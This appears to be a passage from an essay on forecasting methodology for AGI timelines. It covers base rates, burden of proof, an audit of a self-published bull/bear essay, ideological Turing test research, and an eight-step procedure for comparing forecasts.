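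**Burden of proof.** A forecast has no default verdict, unlike a criminal trial, where the prosecution has the burden of proof and the defendant goes free if the evidence is inconclusive. *Forecasting transformative AI* (Karnofsky, 2021) suggests treating the burden of proof as a starting probability, which evidence can raise or lower. It describes a report that estimated the chance of AGI from little more than how long people had been trying to build it and how much they had invested. The report estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range of 1% to 18%, and a 20% chance by 2100.

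The report extends an old puzzle: how likely is the sun to rise tomorrow, if all anyone knows is how many days it has risen so far? In the simplest version, if people have tried something for n years without success, the chance that they also fail for the next m years is:

(n + 1) ÷ (n + m + 1)

Counting from 1956, people had tried to build AGI for 65 years by 2021. The chance of failing for another 15 years was therefore 66 ÷ 81, or 81%, which leaves a 19% chance of AGI by 2036. The report's 8% is easier to defend, because the formula behind the 19% also gives a 50% chance of success in the first year, which is far too high for such a difficult technology.

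Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by 2036 an 8% chance, then finds evidence ten times as probable if AGI is coming by then as it is otherwise. The forecast rises to 47%. A bear who still calls AGI unlikely because nobody has proved it is coming has counted the same scepticism twice, since the low starting probability already included it. Bulls make the same mistake when they assume trends will continue until someone proves they will stop. They should start from how often similar trends have lasted as long as the bull case requires.

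**Standards of evidence.** A bear might dismiss METR's time horizons yet treat an experiment on two research papers as proof that AI lacks judgement. A bull might accept a company's claims about its own unreleased model but demand independent replication of every failure. Both can catch their double standard by asking a question from Lord and colleagues' experiments: would they have trusted the same study if it had pointed the other way?

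**Rebuttals.** If a writer answers every bull argument and no bear arguments, the bull case will look weaker even if the bear arguments could be answered equally well. Each side should get the same number of replies, and the replies should address the date of AGI. For example, "racing is dangerous" doesn't answer the claim that competition between companies will bring AGI sooner.

**Counting arguments.** Either side can make its case look stronger by splitting one reason into several. A bear can list a shortage of training data, the risks of artificial data and the shrinking benefits of larger models as three arguments, even though a new source of good data might weaken all of them.

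**Order.** In his experiment with economists, Koehler also varied which comment people read first. The order didn't change how much agreement they thought there was. But people who read the agreeing comment first were more inclined to think the economists agreed enough to guide policy, averaging 3.25 on a five-point scale, against 2.87 for the others. Order affected only this one of several measures, so the result could be due to chance. Showing half the readers the bear case first takes almost no effort and would reveal any such effect.

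People who expect AGI soon may own shares in AI companies or need investors for their own. People who expect it late may be raising money for a rival approach, or may have spent decades predicting that neural networks would fail. Writers on either side can also damage their reputations by changing their minds. These interests are a reason to discount claims that only the interested person can check, though they don't make an argument wrong. Karnofsky handled this well by disclosing that he helped run Open Philanthropy, the organisation behind several of the reports he relied on.

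### An audit of "The Countdown"

*II. The Countdown* is a self-published essay that sets out a bull case and a bear case and then chooses between them. Alex Brogan signed the introduction to the series, *The Last Invention*, in May 2025. He defines AGI as AI that can do most economically valuable cognitive tasks at a human level, and asks whether it could arrive within five years. He sorts each case into five categories, which match closely:

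| Category | Bull case | Bear case |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentals | Larger models keep gaining abilities and build broader models of the world | Current methods may never produce general intelligence |
| Resources and scaling | Money, chips and talent are growing quickly, and AI is starting to speed up AI research | Good data is running out, and chips and energy cost too much |
| Reliability | Safety training makes models more factual and easier to steer | Medicine, finance and self-driving vehicles need lower error rates than AI has achieved |
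| Alignment and control | Larger models may be easier to understand and supervise | Nobody has a provably safe training method, so governments or companies may call a halt |
| External forces | Investors, governments and public expectations push AI forward | War, regulation, recession or public anger could cut off money and chips |

Brogan then names five technical hurdles: applying a model of the world to unfamiliar situations, learning continually without forgetting, causal reasoning, long-term planning, and recognising one's own uncertainty. He thinks AI that cleared all five would almost certainly be AGI. He ends with ten questions for tracking progress. Five are about the hurdles, and the others are about self-improvement, data and computing power, reliability, alignment, and unexpected new abilities.

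The layout is fair. The main text leaves out both sides' rebuttals, and the appendices give the best argument against each of the 17 bull entries and 19 bear entries. But some rebuttals don't address the claims they answer. In response to the claim that an international race drives AI forward, Brogan says that arms races compromise safety, which could be true without delaying AGI. Three replies to the bull case end by siding with the bull again, and two replies to the bear case end by conceding something to the bear, but that difference is too small to matter.

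The definition of AGI is less consistent. In his discussion of the hurdles, Brogan describes AGI as 99% accurate on roughly half of all economically valuable tasks. But his reliability question sets the threshold above 99.9% on high-stakes tasks, which allows only a tenth as many mistakes. The bear case also uses this stricter standard, so an AI could meet his definition of AGI and still count as a failure there. He points out in an appendix that many industries already accept human error rates far above 0.1%.

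Brogan also places the burden of proof on one side, writing in the bear case that it "appears to be on timelines shorter than five years". An advocate might fairly say this, but Brogan makes no matching demand of the bears in the bull case, and he never gives a starting probability. Outside the bear case, in his own discussion of the hurdles, he repeats that every hurdle would have to be overcome for AGI to arrive soon, and says that history makes slower progress more likely. He then concludes that 2030 is the most probable date.

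These claims can be partly reconciled. Brogan says the abilities tend to improve together, and cites an analysis of 160 benchmarks that found a correlation of 0.91 between reasoning and planning. Shared causes can make it several times more likely that AI overcomes all the hurdles. But he doesn't estimate how much more likely, or explain why he first expects slower progress and then favours 2030.

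The most serious problem is that Brogan doesn't give a number for "most probable", so nobody will be able to say in 2030 how good his forecast was. He compares three periods: 2025 to 2030, after 2030, and "before 2025", which had already ended when he wrote the essay. If only the first two are real possibilities, "most probable" means more than 50%. If he wrote "before 2025" by mistake and meant an earlier part of the decade, "most probable" could mean as little as 34%.

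His tracking questions have the same weakness. Only the question about reliability contains a number, and none has a deadline or names a test. For example, he asks whether models can solve new kinds of tasks with very little extra training. A bull could cite GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 and answer yes, while a bear could answer no because the tasks in that test were only games.

Brogan writes that working outside AI companies gives him freedom from institutional pressures and biases. But he also says on his site's About page that he sold an AI media start-up to a large AI newsletter, and that he is a scout for a venture capital firm with a fund of about $1.3 billion. He is open about both, and neither discredits his arguments. But someone who has made money from public interest in AI has incentives too, and they probably favour a striking forecast.

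### The ideological Turing test

Each side needs to understand the other's case before attacking it. In 2011, the economist Bryan Caplan proposed a way to check this, which he called the ideological Turing test. People pass if they can argue for a view they reject so convincingly that its supporters mistake them for fellow supporters.

Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025) made the idea measurable in *The Ideological Turing Test*. They asked 600 people in Britain for three reasons on each side of a dispute about veganism, Brexit or COVID-19 vaccines. Another 1,200 people rated the reasons without knowing who had written them. A reason written by an opponent passed if people on the side it supported agreed with it at least as much as with their own side's reasons, on average. The pass rate was about 54% for vaccines, 65% for Brexit and 71% for veganism.

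Brand and colleagues made the test easier to pass by removing insults and rewriting every reason in the first person. They also found no sign that people who read more about a topic, or discussed it more with opponents, did better. Those people did worse on veganism by a stricter measure. An AGI forecaster therefore can't assume they know the bear case because they have argued with bears for years.

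Longer statements can also pass as sincere. *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test* reports a study in which 902 Americans wrote at least 100 words about why they belonged to a political party, and about half of them were pretending. When 746 other people tried to pick out the fakes, they did no better than chance. Software got about 70% right, so the fakes differed from the real statements in ways that readers missed.

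Not every study has found this. Econlib describes a 1972 experiment by Dawes, Singer and Lemons with students who supported or opposed the Vietnam War. Supporters rejected more pro-war statements when opponents had written them than when fellow supporters had, and opponents did the same with anti-war statements. More recently, Mike Yeomans found that people were bad at pretending to support or oppose Obamacare.

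None of these studies measured whether passing the test makes anyone a better forecaster. *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity* (Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck, 2025) had 203 people defend their own or the opposite view, but the aim was to reduce hostility. The test is still useful in an AGI comparison because it can show when one of the cases is a caricature.

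In this test, a bear and a bull each write a one-page bull case. Twenty other bulls read both and guess which one the bear wrote. If they picked at random, 15 or more would be right only about 2% of the time, so if that many are right, the bear should find out how they could tell and try again. The judges should also be able to question both writers, because a short statement is fairly easy to fake.

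### From an indicator to a question

Once the sides understand each other, they have to agree on what would change their minds. Newman's essay is a useful starting point because it compares two scenarios. He described the slowest path he could make a good argument for and the fastest he could describe "with a straight face", then looked for differences between them that the public could see.

In Newman's slow scenario, AI keeps improving at self-contained tasks with clear answers but not at messier work. It only about doubles the speed of people looking for new ideas in AI research, and by 2035 it has changed the economy without transforming it. In the fast scenario, AI generates its own training data, speeds up research and learns on the job. Even in this scenario, he found it hard to imagine AGI before the end of 2028 without several unexpected breakthroughs.

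His indicators of the fast path include:

- Methods that work for mathematics and programming also work for tasks without clear right answers.
- AI handles jobs that don't fit in a chat window, such as planning a marketing campaign from a company's scattered files.
- Systems make fewer silly mistakes and become harder to trick.
- People use AI agents for longer and longer tasks, and adoption spreads beyond enthusiasts.
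- Larger models still bring broad improvements, and spending on data centres keeps multiplying.
- At least one breakthrough a year matches the arrival of reasoning models.

Newman thought AI's effect on AI research mattered more than any of these, but doubted that outsiders could see it. On the fast path, he expected major progress on many of the indicators in 2025 and nearly all of them in 2026. The evidence so far is mixed. Spending has grown enormously, but the best result on AA-Briefcase's untidy office tasks was only about 3%. Because "major progress" has no threshold, a bull and a bear can grade the same list differently.

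The indicator about jobs that don't fit in a chat window can become a question with a definite answer:

*Will an AI system complete everything required in at least 25% of AA-Briefcase tasks by 31 December 2027?*

It also needs some rules:

- Only results that the test's makers publish by 31 January 2028 count, and they must use the set of tasks in place on 1 January 2027.
- The system must be on sale to the public. It can have general-purpose memory and tools, but not software written for this test.
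- Nobody may help the system during a task.
- If the makers withdraw the test or find serious errors in it, the question is void.

The two sides should choose a threshold for which they expect different results. At 5%, both might expect a yes, and at 90%, both might expect a no, so they would learn little from either result. Suppose they agree that a yes at 25% has a 60% chance if the bull case is right and a 20% chance if the bear case is right. A yes would then triple the odds on the bull case, and a no would halve them. They should write these figures down in advance so that neither can later call the result irrelevant.

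### A procedure

The following steps put these rules in order. Some have reasonable evidence behind them, and others are untested.

1. **Fix the definition and the date.** Choose one definition of AGI, one deadline and someone to decide whether AGI has arrived. Skipping this step can create a disagreement where none exists, as the gap between the two Metaculus questions shows. The step makes forecasts comparable, which doesn't necessarily make them more accurate.

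2. **Record a base rate and a first forecast.** Everyone writes down how often something similar has happened, and then their own probability. If the 8% that Karnofsky reports for 2021 to 2036 is spread evenly over the period, about 5% remains for the last ten years. A bull may prefer a base rate drawn from past trends in AI, and should record that as well. Top forecasters tend to use comparison classes, though that may not be why they do well. The first forecast will later show whether the exercise changed anything.

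3. **Have sincere believers write each case.** A bull writes the bull case and a bear writes the bear case, with the same word limit, the same deadline and the same access to AI tools. The research that favours sincere dissenters over devil's advocates didn't measure forecasts. The organiser should choose the writers by the quality of their past work, because a weak bear would make any bull case look good.

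4. **Have each side restate the other's case.** Each writer summarises the opposing case until its author accepts the summary, and then takes the ideological Turing test. Experiments show that the test is practical, but its effect on forecasts is unknown. Only after this do the writers exchange rebuttals, with the same number of replies each.

5. **Agree on observations and likelihood ratios.** The two sides write several questions like the one about AA-Briefcase and state how probable each answer is under each case. They should include some that the bear expects to go the bull's way, and the reverse, since a bear who expects failure everywhere is easy to refute unfairly. The Forecasting Research Institute's project on AI risk suggests that no single question will settle much, and that the agreed ratios will be rough estimates.

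6. **Forecast privately.** Each person gives a new probability before seeing anyone else's, and half of them read the bear case first. Privacy stops the first number anyone announces from becoming an anchor for the rest. There is good reason to expect this to help, but no direct test of it on AGI forecasts.

7. **Combine the forecasts.** An average usually beats one group member picked at random, but the group should choose the type of average before anyone reveals a number, because different types can give quite different answers. A single forecaster can use the mixture formula instead. The group should also publish the individual forecasts, since an average of 30% could come from ten people who all said 30% or from a group split between 5% and 55%.

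8. **Score the forecasts later.** Someone who didn't take part grades the short-term questions each year and publishes all the results, including the embarrassing ones. Each question has to name its source from the start, to avoid disputes like the one over *AI 2027*'s software benchmark prediction. Scoring shows who forecasts AI progress well over a year or two. Whether the same people are also good at forecasting AGI itself is unknown.

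No one seems to have tested all eight steps together. Researchers could randomly assign forecasters either to follow the steps or to spend the same number of hours on the same questions however they liked, and then compare the two groups' accuracy on AI developments over the next year. Both groups would need access to the same written material, because otherwise the first might do better simply from having read more.

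A person working alone can follow a shorter version. They can read a bull case and a bear case by people who believe them, such as Todd's and Ruthenis's essays, instead of writing both. They can then summarise the case they find less convincing and ask someone who holds that view what the summary leaves out. Steps 1, 2 and 8 stay the same and take the least time.
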